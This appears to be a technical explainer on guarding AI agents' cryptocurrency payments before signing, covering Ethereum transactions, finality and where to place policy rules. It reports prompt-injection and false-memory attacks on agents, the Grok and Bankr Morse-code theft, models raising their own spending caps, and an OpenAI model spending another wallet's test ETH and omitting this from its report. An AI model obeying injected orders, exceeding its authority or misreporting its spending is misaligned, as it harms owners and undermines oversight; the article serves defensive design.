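# Pre-signing transaction guards for AI agents that move cryptocurrency

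## What a signed transaction commits, and why it cannot be undone

A pre-signing transaction guard is software that inspects each cryptocurrency transaction an AI agent proposes and decides whether the wallet's key may sign it. The agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads things like invoices and price feeds and acts through software tools. If one of those tools spends cryptocurrency, the agent can make payments its owner did not intend. It may misread an invoice, pay the same one repeatedly in a loop, or follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone has hidden in content the agent reads and that the agent treats as its owner's. The guard decides by applying a policy, the owner's written rules on permitted destinations, caps and conditions.

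Guards check a transaction before it is signed because a bad blockchain transaction can lose money permanently. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts this with a request to an ordinary web service, such as one that reports the weather. If that request goes wrong, the program gets wrong information and can ask again. Web services also typically issue keys of limited scope, whereas anyone who holds a blockchain key, or can get a transaction signed with it, controls what is in the account.

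Suppose a small company runs an agent whose wallet holds 50,000 USDC and 4 ETH. USDC is a digital currency that the company Circle issues and redeems at one US dollar each. ETH is the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain, priced here at $2,500, so the wallet is worth $60,000. The agent pays five suppliers in USDC. It also occasionally swaps USDC for ETH on one exchange to replenish the ETH it spends on Ethereum's transaction fees.

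### Keys, contracts and permissions

Ethereum is a ledger of accounts and balances. Thousands of independent computers, or nodes, each keep a copy and update it by the same rules. Some nodes, called validators, take turns adding a block, or batch of transactions, every 12 seconds.

An ordinary account has a secret number called a key. Wallet software uses the key to compute signatures that anyone can check against the account's public address and that nobody can practically forge without the key. The money is an entry on the ledger and isn't stored in the wallet, so the company has to protect the key.

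A smart contract is a program stored at an address on the blockchain, and it runs when a transaction calls it. A token is an asset that a smart contract tracks. For example, the USDC contract keeps a table of balances, and someone owns 50,000 USDC when the table lists that number next to their address. ETH doesn't need a contract because the blockchain itself records who has it.

A wallet's owner can also authorize someone else to take tokens from it later. An approval lets another address withdraw a token from the wallet, up to a stated amount. The exchange in the example needs one because its contract has to withdraw USDC from the wallet to carry out a swap. The owner can grant an approval by sending a transaction, or by signing a message off the blockchain that someone else can submit later. Signed messages can also do other things, for example move tokens directly, and USDC accepts both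 kinds. The signer pays no fee and sees nothing happen, so it is easy to forget that a signed message may have the same effect as a payment.

A smart-contract wallet is an account run by code on the blockchain, which can enforce its own rules when a transaction executes. Algithami credits standards such as ERC-4337 with making these wallets practical by separating the authority to transact from possession of a single key. Ordinary accounts can now gain the same abilities through a transaction type introduced in Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, which lets an account's owner name a contract whose code the account will run (Ethereum developer documentation, *Transactions*). The company's wallet is an ordinary account for now, with one key and no code.

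### The fields of one payment

The agent reads a supplier's invoice for 4,000 USDC and drafts a transaction with eight main fields. The Ethereum Foundation's specification defines the older fields, and the developer documentation for MetaMask, a popular wallet program, explains the two fee fields added later. Prices per unit of gas are in gwei, or billionths of an ETH.

| Field | In this payment | What it fixes |
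|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 17 | How many transactions the account has sent before; each number works once |
| Chain ID | 1 | The blockchain on which the signature is valid (1 is Ethereum) |
| Recipient | Address of the USDC contract | The account or contract that receives the transaction |
| Value | 0 | The amount of ETH to send |
| Call data | `transfer`, the supplier's address, 4,000,000,000 | The contract function to run, and its arguments |
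| Gas limit | 100,000 | The most computation the transaction may consume, in units of gas |
| Maximum fee per gas | 20 gwei | The most the sender will pay per unit of gas, all included |
| Maximum priority fee per gas | 1 gwei | The most of that price that may go to the validator as a tip |

The nonce and the chain ID guard against replay, the reuse of a valid signature later or on another chain. Ethereum began without the chain ID. According to the textbook *Mastering Ethereum*, a proposal called EIP-155 added it to guard against replay. The gas limit and the maximum fee together cap the payment's fees, here at 0.002 ETH, or $5.

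A newcomer would probably expect the supplier's address in the recipient field and 4,000 in the value field. Neither is there. The payment is a change to the USDC contract's table, so the transaction goes to that contract, and its value is zero because no ETH changes hands. Software that looked only at those two fields would find a payment of nothing to a very well-known address. (An empty recipient field means something different again: the transaction creates a new contract.)

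The important details of this payment are all in the call data, a string of bytes. The first four bytes select the function, and for `transfer` they are a9059cbb in hexadecimal. The supplier's 20-byte address comes next, padded with zeros to 32 bytes, followed by the amount, also in 32 bytes. USDC counts in millionths, so 4,000 USDC is encoded as 4,000,000,000, or ee6b2800 in hexadecimal.

*Transactions* decodes a real transfer that starts with the same four bytes and has an amount of 990,206,452. That is about 990 tokens if the token uses six decimal places, as USDC does, but less than a billionth of a token if it uses eighteen, as many do. The call data does not include this number, so anyone checking the amount has to know which contract the transaction calls and how many decimal places its token uses.

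The same documentation uses the term "blind signing" for approving such bytes without knowing what they do. The remedy it describes is ERC-7730, a standard under which developers publish files that translate call data into plain sentences. A wallet can then display something like "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" (WETH is ETH in token form) before a person signs. This works only if someone has written an accurate file for the contract.

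This payment does not record the invoice number, the supplier's name, the reason for paying, or what the agent believed when it drafted the payment. It also does not need to include the sender's address, because nodes work that out from the signature.

### From signature to finality

If the guard lets the payment through, the wallet software signs it. The signature covers every field in the table, so changing even one digit of the amount afterwards would make the signature invalid. The software then sends the signed transaction to a node, which passes it on to other nodes, and it joins a pool of pending transactions that anyone can watch. Eventually a validator includes it in a block. The USDC contract runs, subtracting 4,000 from the wallet's balance and adding it to the supplier's. The wallet now holds 46,000 USDC and slightly less than 4 ETH, and its next nonce is 18.

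The payment is not quite settled at this point, because nodes occasionally receive competing blocks and abandon one in favour of another, an event known as a reorganisation. This seldom cancels a payment. Ben Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, notes that transactions from an abandoned block usually return to the pool and end up in another block automatically. The signature is still valid, so to cancel the payment, the sender would need a conflicting transaction in the winning block.

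A block is final once the blockchain's rules make reversing it practically impossible. On Ethereum, validators lock up ETH as a stake, and a block becomes final after two rounds in which validators holding at least two-thirds of all staked ETH vote for the chain that contains it. Each round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so two rounds take 768 seconds, or just under 13 minutes. Because the average transaction lands halfway through a round, Edgington puts the expected wait at 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

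The wait provides a two-part guarantee. If attackers control less than a third of the stake, only one history can be finalised. If they control more and manage to finalise two conflicting histories, the protocol destroys at least a third of all staked ETH as a penalty. Edgington puts that at almost 13 million ETH, or about $32 billion at the example's price, which nobody will spend to recover 4,000 USDC. *Single slot finality*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, defines a block as final when nobody can remove it without burning at least 33% of the stake.

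A merchant who does not want to wait 15 minutes can accept a weaker assurance. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* describes a test that can indicate, after about 13 seconds, that a block will stay in the chain. The result holds as long as messages between honest validators arrive in under 8 seconds and at least 75% of the stake behaves honestly. When the network is disrupted, the rule falls back on finality.

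Other networks settle at different speeds. A layer-2 network executes transactions on its own machines and posts records of them to Ethereum in batches. Its operator, the sequencer, puts a payment into a block almost at once, but the payment gets Ethereum's guarantee only when Ethereum finalises the block that holds the batch. Base, a layer-2 network that Coinbase started, therefore describes settlement in stages. The early stage has been very reliable, and Base reports that reorganisations have affected less than 0.00000002% of its transactions.

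OP Mainnet's seven-day wait applies only to withdrawals to Ethereum through its standard bridge, so Optimism calls it a common misconception that layer-2 payments take a week to settle. The equivalent wait on Base is five days, or one day when two particular kinds of proof are present. The delay gives others time to challenge a false claim about the layer-2 network's state, but it does not let the sender cancel a mistaken payment.

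Bitcoin has no finality in the strict sense. Its miners compete by computation, so an attacker with enough computing power could always rebuild the chain from an earlier point. Recipients wait until there are enough blocks on top of a payment to make rebuilding prohibitively expensive. The usual number is six, as in Asset Chain's *Block Finality*.

Until October 2026, a Solana block became final only after votes had accumulated over 32 slots, which took 12.8 seconds. The network then switched to a protocol in which validators send their votes directly to one another and finalize a block in one or two rounds, according to Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026). The foundation gives 150 milliseconds as a target for finality. The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) reports the same number but attributes it to Anza, the firm that built the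 protocol, so neither source provides an independent measurement.

| Network | Early confirmation | Finality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | About 13 seconds | 13 to 19 minutes | Ethereum Foundation |
| Base (layer 2) | About 200 milliseconds | About 20 minutes | Base |
| OP Mainnet (layer 2) | About 200 milliseconds | 15 to 30 minutes | Optimism |
| Bitcoin | About 10 minutes (one block) | About an hour, by convention | Asset Chain |
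| Solana | No separate stage | About 150 milliseconds | Solana Foundation |

Ethereum's time to finality is unlikely to fall soon. Its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), and neither of its two main changes concerns finality. Edgington expects the first real step towards faster finality in a later upgrade, "likely sometime in 2027".

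### Why nobody can recall the payment

Once a transaction is included in a block, the company has no right to take its money back, even in the minutes before finality. Finality only removes the risk that the chain itself might change.

Bank transfers and card payments go through institutions that know who the parties are and can freeze or correct an entry, and the law sometimes obliges them to. An Ethereum node has no information about who the parties are. It treats a transaction as valid if the signature is valid, the nonce is the next one, the chain ID is right, and the account has enough ETH for the value and the fee. A payment that the agent drafted under a prompt injection carries the same kind of signature as a legitimate one, and the transaction has no field in which the company could later record that it was deceived.

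There is also no administrator to appeal to. A validator could not put the 4,000 USDC back, because the other validators would reject a block containing a transfer that no valid transaction produced. An ordinary transfer of that balance now requires the supplier's key.

### The ways back, and how far they reach

There are exceptions, and people in trouble do try them.

Until a validator includes the payment, the company can try to replace it by signing a second transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee, typically one that sends zero ETH to its own address. Only one transaction per nonce can enter the chain, so if a validator includes the replacement, the original can no longer go through. Geth, a widely used Ethereum client, by default accepts a replacement only if both fee fields are at least 10% higher. Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds, which leaves little time to notice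 the mistake, sign a replacement and get it included before the original, and on Base there is almost no time. The method works best for payments that have sat in the pool for hours because their fee was too low.

Once the payment is in the chain, the token's issuer may have some power over it. Circle can add an address to a blocklist inside the USDC contract, which stops that address from sending or receiving USDC. This freezes the tokens but does not return them. Blocklisting is also slower than theft, since Circle mostly acts on legal orders and sanctions, while a thief can take less than a minute to swap USDC for ETH, which has no issuer to freeze it.

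The recipient may also return the money. If the agent pays one of the five suppliers twice, a refund is likely, because the agent's owner knows who the supplier is and can email them, and the supplier wants the next order. The refund is a new transaction that the supplier has to sign. If the agent gets one character of the address wrong, the contract will usually credit the tokens to an address for which nobody has a key, and they will stay there permanently.

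The Poly Network theft of August 2021 shows both remedies. An attacker took tokens worth roughly $610 million from this service, which moves assets between blockchains. Tether, which issues the dollar token USDT, froze about $33 million, or 5%. The attacker chose to return nearly everything else over the following two weeks, and the recovery depended almost entirely on that choice.

Finally, the people who run a blockchain can agree to change its rules. Decentralized Thoughts' *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025) uses "social finality" for the belief that they will not do so, which rests on the community's shared expectations rather than on the protocol. That belief was tested in June 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ETH. The fund's own code locked the stolen ETH for several weeks,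 which gave the community time to debate a response. In July, most of the community adopted a hard fork, a change of rules incompatible with the old ones, which moved the fund's ETH to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Those who objected kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic.

Edgington's statement that a social consensus to intervene and rewrite history "has never happened on Ethereum" is true of this episode only in a narrow sense. The fork erased no blocks, and the attacker's transactions are still in the chain. The community instead edited the resulting balances, using a rule that no signature had authorised. The distinction made no practical difference to the victims, who could get their money out either way.

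The DAO had attracted a large share of all the ETH in existence at the time, yet the decision to fork still split the community. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that many Parity wallets relied on, locking up more than 500,000 ETH. Ethereum never adopted a proposal to restore the code. A fork is therefore unlikely to help a company that has sent 4,000 USDC to the wrong place.

### Reverted and reversed transactions

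Block explorers, the websites that display a blockchain's contents, mark some transactions as failed or "reverted". This means that the call failed while it was running, so its changes to the ledger never took effect. Ethereum has no operation for undoing a transaction that has succeeded.

If the wallet held only 3,000 USDC when the 4,000 USDC payment ran, the USDC contract would stop because the balance was too small. No USDC would move, but the company would still pay a fee for the computation, and nonce 17 would be used up. If the transaction ran out of gas instead, the contract's changes would still not take effect, and the network would charge for the whole gas limit, as *Transactions* explains.

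A reverted transaction is still included in a block, and that block becomes final. Inclusion therefore does not prove that a supplier was paid. The company's accounting software must also check the transaction's result, which nodes record in a receipt.

### The last cheap moment to refuse

An unsigned payment is only data, so discarding it costs no fee and uses no nonce. If the guard wrongly refuses it, the agent or a person can propose it again later.

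Once a transaction is signed, anyone who obtains the signed bytes can broadcast it, even days later, provided the wallet has not used the nonce for another transaction and the fee is still high enough. A program that signs first and then decides whether to broadcast has already created that risk, so the guard has to approve or reject a transaction before the agent can use the key.

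## Placing the guard between the agent and the key

A guard is useful only if the agent has no other way to reach the key. Whether it has one depends on where the company runs the guard's rules, which could be in the agent's instructions, in the agent's own program, in a separate service that holds the key, or in a contract on the blockchain. To choose between these, the company first needs to judge how badly the agent might behave.

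### What to assume about the agent

The safe assumption is that the agent may propose any call to any address, for any amount, at any frequency, and with any explanation.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the information an agent has at a given moment as a context c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's prompts, d is outside data such as web pages and price feeds, k is fixed background knowledge, and h is the stored history of earlier interactions. The language model uses c to assign a probability to each sequence of actions the agent could take. An attacker who adds text to p, d or h succeeds if the altered context makes the payment they want likely. Nothing in this arrangement fixes the probability of any payment at zero. The company in the example doesn't control most of d, because its suppliers write the invoices.

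An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. It can misplace a decimal point or conclude that a rule doesn't matter in a particular case. Treating the agent as an opponent lets one set of rules cover these failures as well as attacks. For example, a guard can refuse any payment to an unknown address, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

The key store, the policy, the channel through which the owner approves exceptions, and the guard's source of blockchain data must all be trustworthy. The data source is easy to overlook, but if the guard relies on the agent for the number of decimal places a token uses, or for how much the wallet has already paid out today, the agent controls the result of the check.

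*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI agents that handle money, traces 12 paths by which a failure in one layer of a system causes harm in another without triggering that layer's defences. For example, an instruction hidden in an invoice exploits the language model, but the loss happens on the blockchain, which accepts the transaction because its signature is valid.

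The same survey distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 agent only gives advice. At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review from time to time. At Level 3, people set only the overall goals and constraints. An agent that pays five known suppliers and uses one exchange doesn't need more than Level 1 autonomy, and a guard can keep it at that level.

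### The ElizaOS experiments

Patlan and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, tested whether an agent can protect its own wallet. They used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in assets at the time. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model by having a plugin, or add-on module, hold them and make the transfers. The model only decides when to call the plugin. This kept the keys secret in the experiments.

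Hiding a key from a model does little to keep money safe if the model can get a signature whenever it requests one. Researchers gave an agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to it on X with a request to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent sent the ETH, first on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value, and then on Ethereum.

The researchers then added a defence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. The new text marked content from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This stopped the attack only in simple cases. ElizaOS keeps one history across all its users and platforms and includes it in the model's context. If the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, no prompt-based defence on X blocked the malicious request, apparently because the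 earlier transfer made a new one look normal.

An attacker can write to that history too. The researchers posted a Discord message that contained an invented record of past exchanges and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer ETH, it sent the funds to the address in the invented record. Separately, on a Cosmos test network, the researchers altered an agent's database directly, and the agent redirected a payment even though the user had stated the right recipient.

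To put numbers on this, they built a benchmark called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attack cases, covering basic transfers, trading, and the management of collectible tokens and votes in online organisations. They delivered the attacks either through outside data or as false memories, against four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model ran under a default system prompt, one with security warnings, and one that required the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. All three prompts also marked retrieved content as data. These are the results on the 78 trading tasks for two of the models:

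| Model | System prompt | Success of attacks through outside data | Success of attacks through memory | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 75.1% | 96.2% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o | Security warnings | 21.9% | 74.3% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o | Confirmation | 4.1% | 43.8% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Default | 0.8% | 73.8% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Security warnings | 0.3% | 56.9% | 73 of 78 |
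| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Confirmation | 0.2% | 35.9% | 61 of 78 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never followed malicious instructions in outside data, but attacks using false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time on average across all tasks and prompts. Requiring confirmation helped most in trading, but GPT-4o then completed only 11 of its 78 ordinary tasks, presumably because the benchmark had no user to confirm them. On the tasks about votes and collectibles, GPT-4o mini was slightly more vulnerable to false memories with the confirmation prompt (89%) than with the default one (85%).

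The comparison between the two routes is not quite even. The researchers gave the outside-data attacks more persuasive wording, which included the names of the user and the model, so the gap might be larger than it looks. But the benchmark passes memories to the model alongside the user's request, which probably gives them more authority than a web page.

Training worked much better than prompting. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 ordinary requests. On 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model was no worse at ordinary tasks. They conclude that training models to act like a careful financial officer is a more general solution than allowlists, which they consider cumbersome for people who often pay new addresses.

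A 1.7% failure rate is still high for a wallet holding $60,000, because an attacker can try again by sending another email. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. An allowlist gives the same result however many times the attacker repeats a request. Training still helps because it reduces the number of bad proposals that reach the guard.

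The benchmark's four main models are now old, so the percentages are not estimates for current ones, though the stronger models in the study did resist better. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) examined a different failure in newer models and found that most of ten frontier models raised their own spending cap when they could reach the approval channel. This behavior was not strongly linked to capability.

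### The Grok and Bankr loss

In May 2026 someone lost about $200,000 because text was mistaken for authority. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency trades from plain-language messages, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X.

According to The Insider, which relied on a report by CryptoSlate, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and replied publicly with the result, a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's controller and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker on Base. The theft would not have been possible without a membership token in Grok's wallet, which gave it wider transfer rights on Bankr.

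The attacker did not need to break into either system. Grok translated a message, which is harmless in itself, and Bankr's bot executed a transfer order, which is its purpose. The mistake was to let a language model's output authorise a payment, which meant that anyone who could get Grok to repeat a transfer order could spend from its wallet.

A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said the attacker had returned 80% of the money. The developer left the remaining 20%, about $40,000, for discussion with the DRB community, which might let the attacker keep it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. To fix the problem, Bankr stopped executing commands from Grok's replies. It also advised people who run agent wallets to restrict the network addresses that can use them, limit the permissions of their access keys, and switch off commands from X replies. An earlier version had ignored Grok's replies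 for this reason, but the developers had not carried the rule over into the latest version.

People disagree about the cause of a later breach at Bankr. On 19 May 2026 the company announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, as Bitcoinist (2026) reported. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the link between Grok and Bankr's bot. Austen Allred, who lost the ETH in his wallet, saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his Bankr account, which suggests that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr raised the possibility of malware on users' devices. It halted all transactions and promised to repay the losses, but had not confirmed their total. A guard in front of the key could have refused injected orders, but it could not have stopped a thief who had a copy of the key.

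### Four places for the rules

| Place | What the agent must control to get round the rules | Information available to the guard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing; misleading text in its context is enough | Everything the agent reads | Some ordinary tasks fail |
| Code in the agent's process | The process, its files, or the key in its memory | The transaction and the agent's working data | A little programming |
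| A separate signing service | The service, its administrator's login, or the approval channel | The transaction, past signatures, blockchain data, lists of known threats | Fees, delay, and reliance on the operator |
| A smart-contract wallet | The owner's key, or a flaw in the contract | The call, and the blockchain's state as it runs | Gas, audits, and slower changes |

A rule in the prompt takes a minute to write, and the model applying it has the best information, since its context includes the invoice, the emails about it and the reason for paying. But the rule works only when the model follows it, and the ElizaOS results show that models don't always do so. A prompt rule makes sense as a way to reduce the number of bad proposals.

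A check in the agent's own program is stronger because a persuasive message can't make the code accept a sixth supplier. The ElizaOS plugin could have included such a check. Code in this position can also compare the payment with the invoice file. But many agents can run programs, edit files or install add-ons. Such an agent could alter the check, or use the key without calling it, possibly while just trying to fix an error. A running total of the day's spending would also be lost when the program restarts, unless the developer stores it elsewhere.

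A separate signing service holds the key on a different machine. The agent sends it a proposed transaction, and the service decodes the call data, applies the policy and returns either a signature or a refusal. Even an agent with complete control of its own machine can only send proposals. The service also keeps its own record of what it has signed, so the running total no longer depends on the agent. However, the service doesn't have the invoice, and if the agent forwards a copy, the service can't confirm that it is genuine. A careful company would therefore have its accounting system supply the invoice directly. The company also has to run the service or pay a vendor to run it, and payments to suppliers are delayed whenever it goes down.

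With a smart-contract wallet, the rules run on the blockchain. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), another survey, describes how this works under ERC-4337 (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The agent produces a request called a UserOperation. A shared contract, the entry point, passes the request to the wallet's validation code, which checks the signature and the policy before the call can run. Every node applies these rules, so they still hold if someone steals the agent's key or takes over the signing service. The checks also use the blockchain's state at the moment of execution, so balances and prices can't change between the check and the call.

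On the other hand, the contract cannot read an invoice or a list of known scams, each check costs gas, and anyone can search the code for bugs. An ordinary account, such as the company's, can gain contract code through a transaction type introduced in the Pectra upgrade. Its original key can still sign ordinary transactions that never run that code, so the agent must not have access to the key.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a simpler option, the token approval. The company could keep its 50,000 USDC in an account that the agent cannot use and approve the agent's address to spend 5,000. The USDC contract would then let the agent move no more than 5,000, although the agent could send that amount to anyone. They say an approval can limit the amount of a transaction but, unlike a smart-contract wallet, cannot express rules that depend on context, such as a cap on spending over time. They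 also list "misuse under valid authorization" as an unsolved problem. For example, if the agent pays a real supplier for work the supplier never did, the payment may satisfy every rule on every layer.

For this company, a separate signing service is probably the best place for most of the rules. It keeps the key away from the agent and lets the owner change a limit without writing a smart contract. A check in the agent's program can match payments to invoices, and a smart-contract wallet would be a sensible second barrier if the balance grew much beyond $60,000.

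### What three vendors offer

Several companies now sell wallets with a signing service of this kind. The descriptions of what they do are the vendors' own claims.

Circle lets an owner cap what an agent wallet may send per transaction, day, week and month, and rejects requests that exceed a cap. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can send only 100 USDC a month, so payment of the first 4,000 USDC invoice would fail. The caps apply only to USDC and Circle's euro token, EURC, so they don't cover the example's 4 ETH. The owner can also set allowlists of contracts and recipients for each blockchain.

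Circle documents two gaps in these rules. Its contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls but not who receives an approval, so allowing the USDC contract allows approvals to any address unless a recipient rule restricts them. The policies also apply only to requests that go through Circle, so they can't stop an address that already has an approval from withdrawing tokens. The policies don't work on test networks, so the owner has to try them out with real money.

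MetaMask's Agent Wallet has two modes. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, a "server-wallet" keeps its key in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. The service can simulate each transaction, scan it for known threats and apply the owner's policy. A job that needs approval waits until the owner responds in a phone app or by email. In the other mode, users bring an existing wallet by storing its recovery phrase, the list of words from which software derives the keys, as a setting on the agent's machine. This setup is much closer to a check in the agent's own process. MetaMask's *Trading modes* lists approval under the owner's policy as "coming soon" for these wallets.

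The owner of a server-wallet also chooses how strict the wallet is. Guard Mode enforces allowlists of networks, addresses and token recipients, and MetaMask's *Outflow policy* also caps the value that can leave in any 24-hour period. Beast Mode drops the allowlists and requires approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky.

The product's overview page calls simulation and threat scanning "mandatory", while *Architecture* says only that the server wallet's service "may" perform them. An owner should find out which is right before relying on these checks. MetaMask also offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its checks mark as safe. That limit is a sixth of the example wallet's balance, and the offer would not cover a payment that the checks had not approved.

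Financial IT's *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents* describes a similar design from Coinbase, with caps per session and per transaction and automatic screening for high-risk interactions. Coinbase says it keeps the private keys in its own infrastructure, inaccessible to the prompt and the model. ElizaOS also kept its keys from the model, so the caps and screening are the parts to examine in Coinbase's design.

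### Refusing by default

A guard should refuse any transaction that the policy does not expressly permit. It should therefore refuse a transaction if it cannot decode the call data or if a check fails to finish, for example because the node it queries is down. The usual alternative is a blocklist, which permits everything except known dangers.

Bankr's rule against Grok's replies was in effect a blocklist with one entry, and when the developers left it out of the new version, the payments it had been stopping went through. If they had instead kept a list of accounts whose messages counted as orders and lost an entry, a customer would have complained that the bot was ignoring them. Software often loses rules in rewrites and migrations, and when a guard refuses by default, a lost rule causes a payment to fail.

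Vendors' standard settings do not always include default refusal, so the owner has to set it up. A Circle wallet without a contract allowlist can call any contract, because the transfer limit doesn't restrict calls. Beast Mode in MetaMask is close to a blocklist.

The drawback, as Patlan and colleagues point out, is that a new payee has to wait. A company with five suppliers will seldom notice the delay. An agent that trades newly issued tokens every hour could hardly work with an allowlist of tokens, so its owner would have to rely more on value caps.

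A guard can also pass unlisted transactions to the owner for approval, as MetaMask does in Guard Mode, while Circle rejects them. This is convenient as long as such requests are rare. An owner who gets forty a day will soon approve them without reading, leaving the agent unsupervised in practice. Patlan and colleagues think that manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automation and should be a last resort.

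### Who may change the policy

If the agent can add addresses to the allowlist, a thief who controls it can add their own address and then send funds there. Proposing transactions and changing the policy therefore need separate logins, and the agent should have only the one for proposing. It could reasonably be allowed to lower a cap or freeze the wallet, since those changes can only reduce what leaves the wallet.

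Some vendors require the owner to approve certain policy changes. Circle emails the owner a one-time code, which they must enter to confirm a new rule. MetaMask requires approval to raise the outflow limit in Guard Mode but not in Beast Mode. Such a step protects the policy only if the agent cannot access the account or device that receives the request. An owner who gives an agent broad access to their computer may remove this protection without noticing.

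The policy can also change indirectly. If the guard reads its allowlist from the company's supplier database and the agent maintains that database, the agent can change the policy by editing a contact record. With a smart-contract wallet, changing the policy is itself a transaction, so the contract has to reject calls from the agent's key to the functions that alter its settings.

Even if the agent cannot change the allowlist, the owner can, and Patlan and colleagues note that allowlists fail if an attacker tricks a user into changing them. The company should confirm a supplier's new address as it would new bank details, by calling a phone number it already has. A one-day delay before new addresses take effect would give someone else a chance to object.

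### A guard binds only the key it holds

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model paid for its work from someone else's wallet. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype, which included deploying smart contracts on Sepolia. Deployment there costs a fee in test ETH, but OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

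The model first tried to get free test tokens from developer services. When that failed, it searched 362 addresses derived from publicly known recovery phrases that developers commonly use, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). It chose one with enough test ETH. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the model signed the deployment with that wallet's private key. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

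The financial harm was slight. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI was concerned because the model had relied on its own view of whether anyone would be hurt instead of getting the wallet owner's consent, which it needed. The model, from the recent GPT-5.6 Sol family, had worked around an obstacle without an attacker planting any instruction.

Even a perfect guard on the model's own wallet would have made no difference, because the model never used that wallet's key. Similarly, the agent at the company in the example could have a payment refused by the guard and then find the recovery phrase for a director's personal wallet in a shared folder. None of the company's rules would apply to transactions the agent signed using that phrase. The company therefore has to keep other keys and recovery phrases off every system the agent can read, and stop the agent's machine from sending transactions to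 the blockchain except through the signing service. OpenAI responded similarly, adding restrictions on live internet access in such runs and monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets online without permission. A payments agent needs the internet to read its email and fetch prices, so its owner can narrow that access but not remove it.

The model also reported the task as complete without mentioning whose money it had used. OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs. An agent's report of its own spending therefore can't replace checking the blockchain.

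### The order of checks

The guard puts each proposal through the same steps and refuses it if any step before signing fails. Quick checks on the transaction's own contents come first. Simulation comes late, and signing should follow soon after, because the result depends on the current state of the blockchain, which can change with the next block. Some designs also have a second language model review the proposal, but the same misleading text may fool both models, so the second model's approval should never override another check.

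1. **Decode:** work out which function the call data runs and with what arguments.
2. **Destination:** compare the contract, function, recipient and any spender with the allowlist.
3. **Value:** add the amount to what has already left the wallet and compare the totals with the caps.
4. **Fee:** check that the gas limit and the fee per unit keep the total fee within bounds.
5. **Replay:** check the nonce and chain ID, and whether the company has already paid this invoice.
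6. **Simulation:** run the transaction on a copy of the current state and compare the result with the intended one.
7. **Sign:** give the key exactly the bytes that passed the checks.
8. **Watch:** follow the transaction until it is final, and halt the agent if losses pass a set amount.

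## Restricting contracts, functions and recipients

After decoding a proposed transaction, the guard checks the destination against the allowlist, which lists the only contracts, functions, recipients and spenders it accepts. Cobo, a company that sells wallets for AI agents, gives the example of a token whose creator has made its name an instruction to send all USDC to an attacker. An agent that looks up the name may follow the instruction, but Cobo's policy engine checks only the resulting transaction and blocks the payment unless the attacker's address is already on the list.

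The more precise an allowlist is, the more it protects. An owner can build one by adding rules for the contract, then the function, then the arguments and finally the type of call.

### From contract address to call type

The simplest allowlist contains only contract addresses. The example agent needs two, the USDC contract and the exchange. The guard refuses calls to every other contract, but the agent can still send all 50,000 USDC to a thief, because a USDC transfer is itself a call to the USDC contract.

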